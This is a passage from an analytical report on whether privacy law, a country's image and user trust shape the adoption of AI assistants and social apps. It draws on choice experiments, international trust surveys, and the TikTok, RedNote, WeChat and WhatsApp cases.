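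The null result on location is less certain than 9,000 ratings would normally make it. In the published table, the appropriateness estimates for China and the EU are identical to those for two of the recipient types. This looks like a copying error, which leaves the concern ratings as the usable evidence on location. *PrivacySIM* (2026), a test of whether language models can imitate people's privacy behaviour, also describes what appears to be the same data very differently, with appropriateness varying sharply by recipient and purpose. The two accounts cannot both be right about recipient and purpose. However, *PrivacySIM* does not single out location as important, so the null result on location stands for now.

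The same participants strongly resisted giving chatbots access to their email. On a 100-point scale, their average willingness to do so was 17 in return for more personalised answers and only 25 in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. Smart-Scan needs this access, so Brandimarte and colleagues measured the effect of location on a product that already makes many people uneasy. The effect might be smaller for an app that asks for less.

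Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, estimated the dollar value of particular promises and left countries out. In June 2026, Zou, who works at a company called Profound, had 1,999 American users of AI assistants make six choices each between two imaginary subscription plans or neither. The plans differed in price, in whether people could review the conversations, in whether the company trained its models on them, and in whether answers contained sponsored content. Dividing a feature's effect on people's choices by the effect of a one-dollar change in price gives the feature's value in dollars.

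Avoiding human review was worth $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers $6.46 and avoiding training $2.97. The value of avoiding human review rose from $9.45 for tasks that were not sensitive to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, as would be expected if the preference for protection is real.

The dollar amounts probably overstate what people would pay. Zou left choices of "neither" out of the estimate, so it describes only people who would take some plan, and just 32 percent of ChatGPT users in the same survey were on a paid plan. The ranking is more useful. People valued a promise about who reads their words almost four times as much as a promise about training, although training gets more attention in public debate. Zou suggests that users may be thinking of an employer, a contractor or a government making a request. If governments are part of the worry, a country's state powers over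 data could matter more to users than its rules on AI training. This is a guess, because the plans mentioned only human reviewers.

In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026) varied the features of AI services for five purposes, from administrative help to romance, in an experiment with 1,989 Americans. Privacy affected demand, but the AI's purpose mattered most.

In most of these studies, people's answers had no consequences for them, but *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) put small sums of real money at stake. Its 610 participants chose between a standard basket of goods worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised one worth 35, at 50 coins to the dollar. In two groups, those who chose the AI had to submit personal data that might leak to a pricing algorithm, and a leak raised a price later in the experiment by 30 coins. A comparison group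 also submitted data, but risked the same 30-coin loss through a lottery instead of a leak.

Uncertainty about the odds put people off the AI only when they risked a leak rather than an ordinary loss. When participants knew that the chance of the loss was 30 percent, about half chose the AI in every group. Other participants knew only that the chance lay between 10 and 50 percent. Of these, 56 percent still chose the AI in the comparison group, which faced an ordinary loss. Among those who risked a leak, 42 percent chose it if they had submitted data about their preferences, and 34 percent if they had submitted their age, gender and income range.

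This suggests that a law could raise demand without changing how much people value privacy, by turning a vague danger into one they feel able to judge. The Hong Kong penalty for Smart-Scan may partly reflect the same dislike of the unknown, since many participants probably had little idea what would happen to their emails there. But the experiment gave people a number for the risk, whereas an ordinary user cannot work out the chance of a leak from the GDPR's rights, regulators and fines.

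Erlei and colleagues also let participants bid for a label that would guarantee no leak in a second round. Bids averaged close to 15 coins, the most the label could be worth in money, and they see this as evidence that people will pay for verified protection. This evidence is limited. Bids could range from 0 to 30, so anyone unsure could have picked the midpoint of 15, and the comparison group, for whom the purchase only removed the lottery, bid about as much. An effect specific to privacy appeared after participants learned the outcome, when those whose data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 coins and those who had lost the lottery did not.

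The last experiment tests the effect of a country's image without involving data protection. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot over three rounds. Half were told it was "DiscoveryAI", an American model, and half that it was "ZhengheAI", a Chinese one, but both were OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before the conversation, participants rated the "Chinese" model about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on human-like trust, which covers goodwill and integrity. They trusted the two equally to be competent. The chatbot argued against each person's opinion and moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale under either label.

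The researchers excluded anyone who could not recall what they had read about the chatbot, so the remaining participants had noticed the label. A Chinese name can therefore make people trust a service somewhat less before first use, even when nobody mentions data or law. This makes it more likely that some of the Hong Kong penalty was about image. The participants did not choose which chatbot to talk to, though, so the experiment does not show how many would have refused the Chinese one. Those who talked to it treated its arguments like those from any other source.

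### The privacy paradox

In the study by Tran and colleagues, 82% of ChatGPT users rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and about a third had discussed their finances. Researchers call this gap between people's stated privacy concerns and their behavior the privacy paradox.

*The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), by the economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker, reports a well-known experiment with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Many students, including some who said they cared about privacy, handed over their friends' email addresses when offered free pizza. The order in which digital wallets appeared on a screen also affected which one students picked, often against their stated wishes. In Zou's summary, small frictions and incentives outweighed stated preferences.

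People's choices can differ from their stated privacy concerns even when the choices are hypothetical. In *AI-driven public services and the privacy paradox*, researchers asked a representative sample of 1,048 citizens whether they would download an app for an AI-driven public service. The citizens expressed general concern about privacy, but the amount of personal information the app demanded did not affect their answers.

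Later work disputes what the gap means. Erlei and colleagues suggest that the lemons problem explains part of the paradox because it leaves people unable to act on their concern. Zou's survey gives this some support. More than 80 percent of her respondents were concerned about the use of their conversations, but roughly 60 percent did not know whether their assistant trained on them. Zou counted how many of five protective measures each person had taken, such as deleting their history or using temporary chats. Knowing the training policy was associated with 0.34 more measures, and each extra point of concern on a five-point scale with 0.17 more. She concludes that a lack of information, rather than indifference, keeps people from taking these measures.

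The comparison between knowledge and concern depends on the units. A person either knows the policy or does not, while concern is measured from 1 to 5. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of concern is associated with about 0.67 more protective measures, twice the figure for knowledge. Protective action could also lead to knowledge, since someone looking for the setting that turns off training will learn the policy. Zou's data show that knowledge and protective action go together, but not that telling people about a law would make them act on it.

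Another reply is that people have no settled privacy preferences for their behaviour to contradict. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which people demanded considerable compensation to reveal sensitive facts but would not pay even much smaller sums to protect the same facts. If the value people put on privacy depends on whether the researcher offers money or asks for it, there is no particular reason to treat either value as the true one. Merlo's systematic review, *Context-Contingent Privacy Concerns and Exploration of the Privacy Paradox*, starts from the observation that people also apply different standards of data protection in different contexts.

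There may also be less of a contradiction than the name implies. The teacher in Lisbon can worry about who reads her questions and decide anyway that understanding her diagnosis is worth the risk. She might still prefer a protected service if it helped her equally well.

### What hypothetical choices can show

Prince and Wallsten defend the method by citing studies of hypothetical bias, the tendency to overstate what one would buy when no money changes hands. In those studies, the bias inflated total demand, but estimates of how demand shifts when one feature changes were still sound. If the same holds here, 11 points could be a fair estimate of the difference between Europe and Hong Kong even if too many people said yes to Smart-Scan in both cases. Prince and Wallsten acknowledge, as a limitation of their own surveys, that they neither collected the data they asked about nor paid anyone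 for it.

Even a sound estimate of this kind applies only to people who have noticed the feature, and most of Zou's respondents did not know a basic fact about a product they already used.

Smart-Scan also had no competitor, so participants didn't have to give up a better assistant to get European storage. As in the logit example, the 11 points would shrink against a strong competitor. The other two designs left out quality too, since Zou's plans had no brand names and Prince and Wallsten told respondents to treat everything outside the privacy packages as identical.

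None of the experiments compared a legally enforceable privacy guarantee with a company's own promise. In Zou's choices, some plans came without human review, with no indication of whether a regulator enforced this. The case for strict law depends on that comparison, because if users value a company's promise as much as an enforceable guarantee, a firm from a loosely regulated country can match the offer just by making a promise.

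The experiments are also limited by who took part. Most of the answers came from Americans and Europeans, and in India, the poorest of Prince and Wallsten's seven countries, none of the 25 premiums was distinguishable from zero. A government that hopes strict rules will win foreign users needs to know what people would choose in places such as Kenya and Indonesia, where American, Chinese and European services compete and none has a home advantage. None of these experiments offered people there that choice.

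## Surveys: whose AI and whose regulators people say they trust

Surveys cover Kenya, Indonesia and other countries that the choice experiments left out. They measure trust both in the governments that regulate AI and in the AI products themselves. Strict rules can win foreign users through trust only if trusting a government to regulate AI leads people to trust that country's AI products, and that trust changes which products they use.

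### Which regulators people trust

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a report by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, draws on interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries and 3,605 in the United States, all from early 2025. In the median country, 55 percent of respondents had at least some trust in their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively", compared with 53 percent for the European Union, 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China.

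The EU's lead over the United States and China is weaker where European firms would have to win new users. Of the 15 countries outside both the EU and the United States, the EU came first in only five: Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and Turkey. The United States led in India, South Korea, Israel, Kenya and Brazil, and China led in Indonesia, South Africa, Argentina and Mexico. The United States and China tied at 79 percent in Nigeria. Some margins were only a point or two, but Turkey was the only one of the survey's nine middle-income countries where the EU led. People in 10 of the 15 countries also trusted their own government more than any of the three powers.

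The answers seem to reflect general feelings about each power more than knowledge of its rules. In Poland, 61 percent of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, against 17 percent of those with an unfavourable view. In Kenya, 49 percent of respondents had heard nothing about AI, yet 77 percent expressed trust or distrust in the EU as its regulator, so at least 26 percent of respondents gave an opinion despite having heard nothing about AI. Few of them can have had the GDPR in mind, and the question did not mention data protection.

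*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents Pew's 2026 survey, which covered 37 countries but asked about foreign regulators in only some of them. In seven middle-income countries, a median of 43 percent trusted China as a regulator, 35 percent the United States and 34 percent the EU (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka were among the places that preferred China, and none of them took part in 2025, so these figures do not show that trust in the EU has fallen. Moira Fagan of Pew linked the result to warmer views of China in many middle-income countries. If she is right, China gained trust as a regulator without people learning anything new about its regulations.

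### Which AI brands people trust

The polling company Morning Consult asks people every day whether they trust particular brands "to do the right thing". *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) uses the results to calculate net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. Each monthly figure is based on 700 to 5,000 surveys per brand in each country. In spring 2026, ChatGPT's net trust was positive in all 28 countries covered, from 80 points in Nigeria and 73 in India down to 3 in Canada. It averaged about 50 in Asia and South America and 20 in Europe.

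A brand's country of origin does not fully determine how much people trust it. In the United States, 16 percent trusted China's DeepSeek, 16 percent distrusted it and 68 percent had no opinion. More Americans trusted OpenAI (32 percent), but more also distrusted it (23 percent). Among Americans who knew of xAI, Elon Musk's American AI company, it was the fifth most distrusted of roughly 3,200 brands.

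The consultancy Public First polled 18,000 people in 15 countries. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most saw China ahead of the United States on AI capability, but that China trailed on trust. People who think a country makes the best AI may still hesitate to rely on it, although the poll does not show whether data, politics or something else puts them off.

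### Trusted regulators and the AI people use

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) uses data from the company's software, adjusted for each country's mix of devices and internet access, to estimate the share of working-age people who used generative AI. The table shows its late-2025 estimates beside the Pew and Morning Consult results.

| Country | Trust the EU to regulate AI | Trust the US to regulate AI | Net trust in ChatGPT | Used generative AI |
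|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 71% | 33% | +22 | 29% |
| Netherlands | 68% | 35% | +10 | 39% |
| Spain | 61% | 34% | +36 | 42% |
| Canada | 57% | 33% | +3 | 35% |
| France | 47% | 21% | +20 | 44% |
| United States | 43% | 44% | +18 | 28% |

Most of the AI that Europeans use is probably American, though this is an inference rather than a measured market share. Microsoft found that DeepSeek's adoption remained low in Europe, and the other leading assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, come from American companies. European products such as Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, may hold a minority. Germans and the Dutch are about twice as likely to trust the EU as the United States to regulate AI, but this has not made European assistants the usual choice.

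Trust in the EU may still affect which AI people use. The GDPR applies to ChatGPT when it serves people in Europe, so a Dutch user who trusts regulators to make OpenAI comply has less reason to look for a European assistant. Trust in regulators would then extend to every AI product sold in Europe, and could increase total use without helping European firms. The surveys cannot distinguish this from trust having no effect, because none of them linked people's trust in regulators to the assistants they use.

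Trust in an American product can also rise while the reputation of the United States falls. Global views of the United States worsened in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026). Yet Laughlin shows that net trust in ChatGPT rose by 4 to 5 points in France, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom between April 2025 and April 2026. It fell by 3 points in Canada and 6.5 in Australia, where anger at the US government may have lowered trust in ChatGPT, though trust also slipped in the United States.

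### How Chinese users see Chinese AI

In China, trust in the state seems to go with trust in domestic products. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China between February and April 2025, all of whom had used both a Chinese and a foreign AI tool in the previous three months. They rated DeepSeek slightly above ChatGPT for competence and reliability (3.58 vs. 3.50 on a scale from 1 to 5). The gap was wider for emotional trust (3.44 vs. 3.18), which included willingness to share one's emotional state and creative ideas with the model and so is close to a measure of willingness to disclose information.

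DeepSeek's advantage was larger among users with more trust in the government's handling of AI. The table compares users whose trust was one standard deviation below average with those one standard deviation above.

| Measure | Trust in institutions | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence and reliability | Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Competence and reliability | High | 3.81 | 3.62 | +0.19 |
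| Emotional trust | Low | 3.20 | 3.11 | +0.09 |
| Emotional trust | High | 3.68 | 3.25 | +0.43 |

People who trusted institutions also rated ChatGPT higher, so some respondents are more inclined to trust in general. Only DeepSeek's gain beyond ChatGPT's concerns national origin. The questions about institutions covered officials and AI policy, not privacy law, so either patriotism or confidence in legal protection could explain that gain. The sample leaned towards young students and left out everyone who uses only Chinese tools. Because Huang and colleagues surveyed people once, they could not tell whether trust in the state leads people to trust DeepSeek or pride in DeepSeek improves their opinion of the state.

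The interviews with 20 AI users in Shanghai described in Melbourne Asia Review suggest several motives. Seventeen of the 20 strongly preferred Chinese tools. The office worker who expected protection in China said that if her data leaked to the United States, she would not even know which number to call. A teacher preferred the Chinese assistant Doubao because it felt like supporting "our own team". A graduate student normally used DeepSeek because ChatGPT might pass her data to the American government, but she used ChatGPT to complain about her university so that the Chinese government would not find out what she had said.

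### Protection for insiders, exposure for outsiders

A data governance regime restrains companies and gives the state access to the data they hold. People in the country can use the restraints because they speak the language, know which office to contact and can go to court. People abroad face the same state access but find the restraints much harder to use. The office worker in Shanghai can feel protected by Chinese privacy law, but to enforce it against DeepSeek, the teacher in Lisbon would have to pursue a complaint in China, and she has no way of knowing whether state security has read her messages.

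American law creates a similar divide, because Section 702 surveillance targets only non-Americans abroad. An American and a Portuguese user of ChatGPT can therefore both be right when they disagree about how safe their messages are.

A state's access to data can also worry its own residents more than it worries foreigners. The graduate student's complaints could cause her trouble in China, but American agencies have little reason to care about a quarrel at a Chinese university. For those messages, she gains more from being out of her own government's reach than from having legal rights at home. Someone in Portugal who criticizes the Portuguese authorities might prefer a foreign service for the same reason. A strict domestic law would not reassure either of them if they fear the state that enforces it.

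The popularity of a country's AI regulation at home is poor evidence of its appeal abroad. In the Pew survey, 89 percent of Indians trusted India to regulate AI, but Pew did not ask people in other countries about India. Outsiders also disagree about which states are threatening: 61 percent of Kenyans trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 7 percent of Japanese people. A European firm's customers in Nairobi have rights under the GDPR, but to use them they would have to know this and be able to complain from another continent.

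### High trust without strict privacy law

The United Arab Emirates is not known for strict privacy law, yet Microsoft estimates that 64 percent of its working-age population used generative AI in late 2025, the highest share in the world. Microsoft also cites a survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which about 67 percent of people there trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States and a similar average in Western Europe. It credits early action by the government, which appointed an AI minister in 2017, used AI in public services, and preferred general principles and supervised trials to detailed rules. Microsoft sells AI, so it has an interest in praising light regulation.

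The Emirates show that a country can have high trust and high use without famously strict rules, but they don't show that light rules cause either. Norway, Ireland, France and Spain ranked third to sixth for use, and all four apply the GDPR. France had far higher use than the United States, even though trust in AI is about equally low in Western Europe and America. Wealth, internet access, a young population and government promotion could all raise use regardless of privacy law. *Global AI Adoption in 2025* attributes South Korea's rise from 26 to 31 percent within half a year to better Korean-language models, a craze for AI-generated images and new national policies, including a law on AI. Because these changes happened together, the law's contribution can't be separated from the rest.

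People in some countries also give more favourable answers about almost everything to do with AI, which can create misleading correlations. Across the 21 countries covered by both Pew's 2025 survey and Morning Consult's tracking, net trust in ChatGPT has a correlation of 0.68 with trust in the United States as a regulator, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with trust in China as a regulator is higher, at 0.74, and Chinese regulation cannot be the reason people trust an American chatbot. General enthusiasm for AI is a better explanation than trust in American regulation carrying over to an American product, since Poushter and colleagues found that people who are excited about AI tend to trust every regulator more. The correlation between trust in ChatGPT and trust in the EU as a regulator is slightly negative, at −0.19.

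Interview methods may add to these differences. Pew interviewed people in person in Nigeria, India and Indonesia but by phone in Canada and most of Europe, and people may be more polite face to face. Where criticising the government is risky, some respondents will also overstate their trust in it.

Using AI could also lead people to trust it. In Japan, ChatGPT and Gemini each gained about 15.5 percentage points in their share of users in the year to April 2026, and trust in both rose too. People may have come to trust the assistants because they found them useful. In the United States, by contrast, use kept growing after trust began to fall. Laughlin reports that 31 percent of Americans said they used AI chatbots in May 2024 and 49 percent in April 2026, while average net trust in ten AI brands fell from 12 points in October 2025 to 8.5 the following April. Gallup also found that people in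 wealthy nations with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, according to Gault (2026), *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*.

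## TikTok, WeChat and messaging apps: what users did when privacy became news

Like chatbots, TikTok has gained users despite public distrust. The short-video app, from the Chinese company ByteDance, grew for years amid warnings that the Chinese state could access its users' data. Social and messaging apps have a longer record than chatbots, including bans, a change of owner and privacy scandals with known dates. Researchers can use these events to see whether people left, where they went and whether they came back.

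### TikTok's growth during the warnings

In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business on national security grounds. In 2022 BuzzFeed News reported, based on leaked recordings of meetings, that ByteDance staff in China had repeatedly accessed Americans' data. Later that year the company admitted that employees had used TikTok data to look for journalists' sources. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell the app or lose the American market.

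TikTok had 93 million monthly users in the United States in September 2020 and more than 170 million by 2025, according to a U.S. District Court (2025) ruling in Washington that rejected an antitrust case against Meta. Pew Research Center's *8 facts about Americans and TikTok* (2026) reports that 21 percent of American adults used TikTok in 2021, 33 percent in 2023 and 37 percent in 2025. Pew switched from phone interviews to web and mail after 2021, which may explain part of the rise between 2021 and 2023. Support for a ban fell from 50 percent in March 2023 to 34 percent two years later. People who still wanted a ban tended to mention data security and Chinese ownership. Among adult users, 95 percent gave entertainment as a reason for using the app.

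European authorities had the same worry. The European Commission took TikTok off its staff's phones in 2023, and in May 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined the company €530 million, mostly for letting staff in China access Europeans' data without the safeguards the GDPR requires. Even so, TikTok had 189 million monthly users in the EU by August 2026, 9 million more than half a year earlier, according to the company's legally required disclosures (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok continues to add users in EU*).

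TikTok might still have grown faster without the warnings, but we can't compare it with a similar country where nobody heard the news. Some people who feared Chinese access probably never installed the app, and they would not show up as a fall in users. But there were too few of them to stop TikTok from becoming one of the largest apps in both places.

### Where users went when governments banned TikTok

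India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps at the end of June 2020, two weeks after a deadly clash on the Chinese border. The government accused the apps of sending Indians' data abroad. The ban removed TikTok for everyone, so it is evidence of what Indians chose next but not of how many shared the government's concern.

The Indian apps Moj and Josh launched within days of India's TikTok ban, and older Indian apps such as Chingari and Roposo added video tools, according to Apptopia's *What India's TikTok ban could mean for US social media*. Downloads of the Indian apps soared. Some of the new apps attracted former TikTok stars, investors and even government support, as The Financial Gazette's *The ghosts of India's TikTok* recounts. Then Instagram launched its short-video feed, Reels, and YouTube followed with Shorts. Both American services already had large Indian audiences, and the start-ups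 could not keep up. Apptopia found that Instagram was the main beneficiary about a year later.

The economist John List, whom Meta hired as an expert witness, measured the shift to Facebook and Instagram after India banned TikTok. He compared India with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries chosen to match India's usage before the ban. The control estimates what usage would have been without the ban. Nine months after the ban, Indians spent over 60 percent more time on Facebook, while time in the control had not changed. Time on Instagram rose by 150 percent in India and by about 25 percent in the control, so Instagram use was about twice what it would otherwise have been (2.5 divided by 1.25).

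Meta was defending itself against the FTC's monopoly charge, so it had a motive to present TikTok as a close competitor. The FTC had the opposite motive, and the judge found the evidence persuasive. Some of Instagram's gain probably came from Reels, which launched during the same months and would have been especially attractive in a country without TikTok.

Most of the attention TikTok lost in India that summer went to American companies, whose data American agencies can demand. Home bias should have been at its strongest then, because people were angry with China, the government was promoting domestic apps, and TikTok, which had dominated short video, was gone. India had no general data protection law at the time, so a wish for legal protection can hardly explain the choice either. The apps that gained were the ones people already had on their phones.

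Something similar happened on a small scale in Nepal, which banned TikTok from November 2023 to August 2024, citing harm to social harmony. In *Regulating Social Media* (2025), 86 percent of 108 respondents named Instagram as an alternative during the ban and 58 percent named Facebook. Most had already used both, and many said Reels served much the same purpose as TikTok.

### From TikTok to RedNote

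The American law took effect on 19 January 2025, two days after the Supreme Court upheld it. TikTok went offline the evening before and stayed down for about 14 hours, until Trump, who was about to take office, promised not to enforce the ban. The internet company Cloudflare saw requests for TikTok's addresses fall by as much as 85 percent. *The fall and rise of TikTok (traffic)* (Tomé, 2025) shows that they were only 7 percent below normal by the early hours of 21 January. Apple and Google kept the app out of their American stores until mid-February (Soo, 2025, *TikTok is back in the Apple and Google app stores*).

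In the days before the shutdown, hundreds of thousands of Americans who called themselves "TikTok refugees" joined RedNote, a Chinese app for lifestyle posts and shopping known in China as Xiaohongshu. TikTok had moved Americans' data to servers run by the American company Oracle, but RedNote served its new users on the same platform as its Chinese ones, under Chinese law. Switching to RedNote therefore moved these users' data closer to the Chinese state, although Congress had acted to keep Americans' data away from it.

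Estimates of how many did so vary enormously.

| Estimate of RedNote's daily users in the United States | Before the rush | Peak, January 2025 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarweb, reported on 17 January | About 300,000 | 3.4 million | |
| Similarweb, reported on 26 January | | 32.5 million | 16.25 million on 20 January |
| Sensor Tower | | 1.3 million | 800,000 in March |

The first row comes from West Hawaii Today's *Chinese app RedNote gained millions of US users this week* (2025), the second from TechNode's *Xiaohongshu's US user base plummets amid TikTok ban suspension* (2025), and the third from the trade publication Tubefilter (2025). The 32.5 million figure is almost certainly wrong or counts something else, perhaps web visits. It equals about 40 percent of the 82.2 million Americans who, by Similarweb's own estimate, used TikTok each day that week. *Machine Translation in the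 Wild* (2026) cites research that estimates a total of just over three million English-speaking arrivals.

By the more believable figures, RedNote's American audience never exceeded about 4 percent of TikTok's. The episode therefore shows that a few million people were untroubled by Chinese law or cared more about something else. It is weak evidence about the other 96 percent, many of whom may have disliked the idea of a Chinese app, and most of whom had no need to move because TikTok was back within a day.

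During the 14 hours TikTok was unavailable, people mostly switched to other apps. Among those who tried to open TikTok and moved to another app within five minutes, the largest share of time went to Facebook, followed by Instagram and YouTube, according to the U.S. District Court. Americans spent 58 or 72 percent more time on Instagram than on earlier weekends, depending on the measure, and teenagers spent twice as much.

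Few of the refugees kept posting on RedNote. *Refugees of the Digital Space* (Feng, Dong and Lei, 2025) collected the posts of about 2,000 users found through searches for terms such as "TikTok Refugee". The group published 2,106 posts on 19 January and 64 on 4 April, by which time most were inactive (fewer than three posts in the period). The count excludes people who only watched, so actual use probably fell less sharply. Sensor Tower recorded a 91 percent drop in RedNote downloads in the five days after TikTok returned to the app stores, but daily use was still about a quarter above its earlier level, according to The Star's *Rednote fades as TikTok doubles downloads on return to iPhones* (2025). Diandian's *With 2.8 Million Daily Active Users and Steady Revenue Growth* (2026) describes slow growth abroad a year later, though the 2.8 million in the title probably covers many countries.

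Anger at Washington was one reason for joining RedNote. Using the app felt like "a cheeky middle finger to the US government", in words TechCentral reported. Marketing may have helped too, since RedNote's American advertising rose 110-fold from a year earlier, according to *RedNote sings in light of TikTok's looming ban* (Lee, 2025). RedNote also added automatic translation on 18 January, which made the app far easier for newcomers. Curiosity seems to have mattered as well. In Tomé's figures, traffic to TikTok alternatives, driven mainly by RedNote, more than doubled within a week in France and Germany and almost doubled in Portugal, where TikTok was working normally. Many people left when they ran into government-ordered censorship, according to Tubefilter. Chinese state power therefore put some users off by controlling what they could post, but there is no sign that fear of surveillance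 made them leave.

### TikTok's American owners

In January 2026 TikTok put its American operations into a joint venture backed largely by non-Chinese investors, including Oracle, which took charge of Americans' data and the recommendation system. This was close to what Congress had demanded. If Chinese ownership had been keeping many Americans away, we would expect some of them to have joined after the change, and existing users to have been relieved.

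The number of people deleting TikTok rose by nearly 150 percent in the five days after its US takeover, according to Sensor Tower figures in EMARKETER's *TikTok uninstalls surge 150% after app's US takeover*. This percentage is hard to interpret without the usual number of deletions. If 50,000 people normally deleted TikTok each day (an invented figure), a 150 percent rise would mean 375,000 extra deletions in five days, or 0.4 percent of the daily audience. Daily use fell by more than that, from about 92 million users to between 86 and 88 million, before recovering to more than 90 million, according to Similarweb estimates in Gülen's (2026) *TikTok US usage rebounds to 90 million after ownership transition*.

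Within about a week, the company issued a new privacy policy, its owners changed, and a winter storm cut power to a data centre, disrupting the service for several days.

Much of the anger over the privacy policy concerned a passage that let TikTok collect information on "citizenship or immigration status" and other sensitive subjects. That wording was at least 17 months old, as EMARKETER notes that it appears in an archived version from August 2024. Gülen explains that California law requires companies to list the sensitive data they may receive, including anything people mention in their videos. Other parts of the policy were new to Americans, such as permission to track users' precise location and collect data from their conversations with TikTok's AI features.

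Europe provides a rough comparison for the location tracking. TikTok's European policy had included it since October 2025, according to *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations* (Duong and Naidu, 2026). TikTok had neither a new owner nor an outage in Europe, and its monthly EU audience grew over the next half-year. The clause alone does not seem to have driven many people away. A monthly count could miss a dip of a few days, though, and Europeans may have felt safer because the GDPR restricts what the company can do with location data.

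The new owners worried people for political reasons as well as privacy reasons. Creators told followers not to "feed your data to Oracle" and predicted censorship of pro-Palestinian speech, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gen Z are rebelling against TikTok USA by installing another app*. The old phrase about immigration status probably caused alarm because an American company with ties to the Trump administration now held the data. For someone who fears deportation, moving the data from Chinese to American control reduced their privacy.

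The power cut broke search, likes, comments and the recommendation feed. EMARKETER's *TikTok user activity bounces back following errors and uninstalls* reports that activity returned to normal once TikTok announced a repair. The policy and the owners were still in place, so their combined lasting effect was probably a loss of fewer than 2 million users, or about 2 percent. Even that loss may have had another cause, because daily use had already been gradually falling from 100 million in the autumn.

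The recovery after the repair does not prove that the outage caused the dip, because people who had stayed away in protest might have returned within days as their anger faded. The outage and users' distrust also strengthened each other. Users who already distrusted the new owners took the glitches for deliberate censorship, but the same power cut a year earlier would probably have only annoyed them. No calculation can therefore divide the lost users neatly between the two causes.

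Competing apps picked up few of the missing users. UpScrolled, which promised not to secretly hide posts, reached 138,500 daily users on 28 January and soon fell back to 68,000. Skylight Social peaked at 81,200 and dropped to 56,300. Even if everyone at these peaks had come from TikTok, they would account for only about 5 percent of the dip. Lichtenberg reports that UpScrolled passed 2.5 million users worldwide, but that total counts everyone who had signed up, and far fewer opened the app on a given day.

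### WeChat's two sets of rules

WeChat, from the Chinese company Tencent, is China's main messaging app and also handles payments, shopping and public services. Tencent runs it as two services. People who register with a mainland Chinese phone number get Weixin, under Chinese terms. Everyone else gets WeChat, under separate terms with a Tencent company in Singapore. The two groups can message each other, so a student in Toronto and her mother in Chengdu may share a chat that falls under two sets of rules.

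In *One App, Two Systems* (2016), the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that WeChat blocked politically sensitive keywords for accounts registered with mainland Chinese phone numbers, and continued to block them after a user switched to a foreign number. International accounts did not face the same censorship.

A second study, *We Chat, They Watch* (2020), found that Tencent nevertheless analysed what international users sent. WeChat keeps a list of digital fingerprints of forbidden files and blocks any match immediately. A sensitive file that is new to the system gets through at first, because WeChat takes time to analyse it. The researchers created sensitive files with new fingerprints and sent them only between international accounts. When they later sent the same files to a Chinese account, WeChat blocked them at once, so it must have already analysed them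 and added their fingerprints to the list. International users' messages were thus helping to train a censorship system aimed at people in China, with no sign of this in the app. Tencent replied that content shared among international users was private.

Tencent had already tried hard to win foreign users for WeChat. In 2013 it hired the footballer Lionel Messi for a global advertising campaign and announced 100 million registered accounts outside China. Registrations are a weak measure of use, and WeChat did not displace WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger or the Japanese app Line in their main markets. The people who use WeChat outside China are still mostly those with family, friends or business in China.

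WeChat's overseas campaign stalled years before the Citizen Lab showed that Tencent was analysing international messages, which makes fear of surveillance a less likely explanation. TikTok, whose parent company is subject to the same Chinese laws, drew far more public warnings yet gained more than 170 million American users. A newcomer can enjoy TikTok without knowing anyone on it, but WeChat is of little use to someone whose friends are all on WhatsApp, however good its privacy protections are.

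People with ties to China support this explanation. They keep using WeChat because China blocks WhatsApp and Signal, which makes WeChat the practical way to reach family there. If privacy decided who used the app, they should have been the first to leave, since many of them know more about Chinese censorship than other Americans do and have more to fear from it because they may have relatives in China. Chinese restrictions on foreign apps therefore influence which app people use in the United States.

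A court case showed how few alternatives American WeChat users had. In August 2020 President Trump ordered a ban on transactions involving WeChat, alongside his order against TikTok. American WeChat users sued, and in September Laurel Beeler, a federal judge in California, blocked the ban hours before it was to start. She held that the ban raised serious free speech questions, partly because many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for WeChat. President Biden withdrew the order in 2021.

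People who use WeChat may still care about surveillance. They may avoid certain subjects or save sensitive conversations for other apps, as the graduate student in Shanghai did when she took her complaints about her university to ChatGPT. WeChat's small following outside China doesn't show that people there care about surveillance, because those without contacts in China would have little reason to use it even if it protected their privacy perfectly.

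### WhatsApp's notice and the rush to Signal

The strongest case of people switching apps over privacy came in January 2021. WhatsApp showed its 2 billion users a pop-up asking them to accept new terms by 8 February or lose access, as The Independent reported. The terms covered data sharing with Facebook, and many people took them to mean that Facebook would read their messages, which it could not do because WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that the problem was other data, such as phone numbers and how long and how often people used the app.

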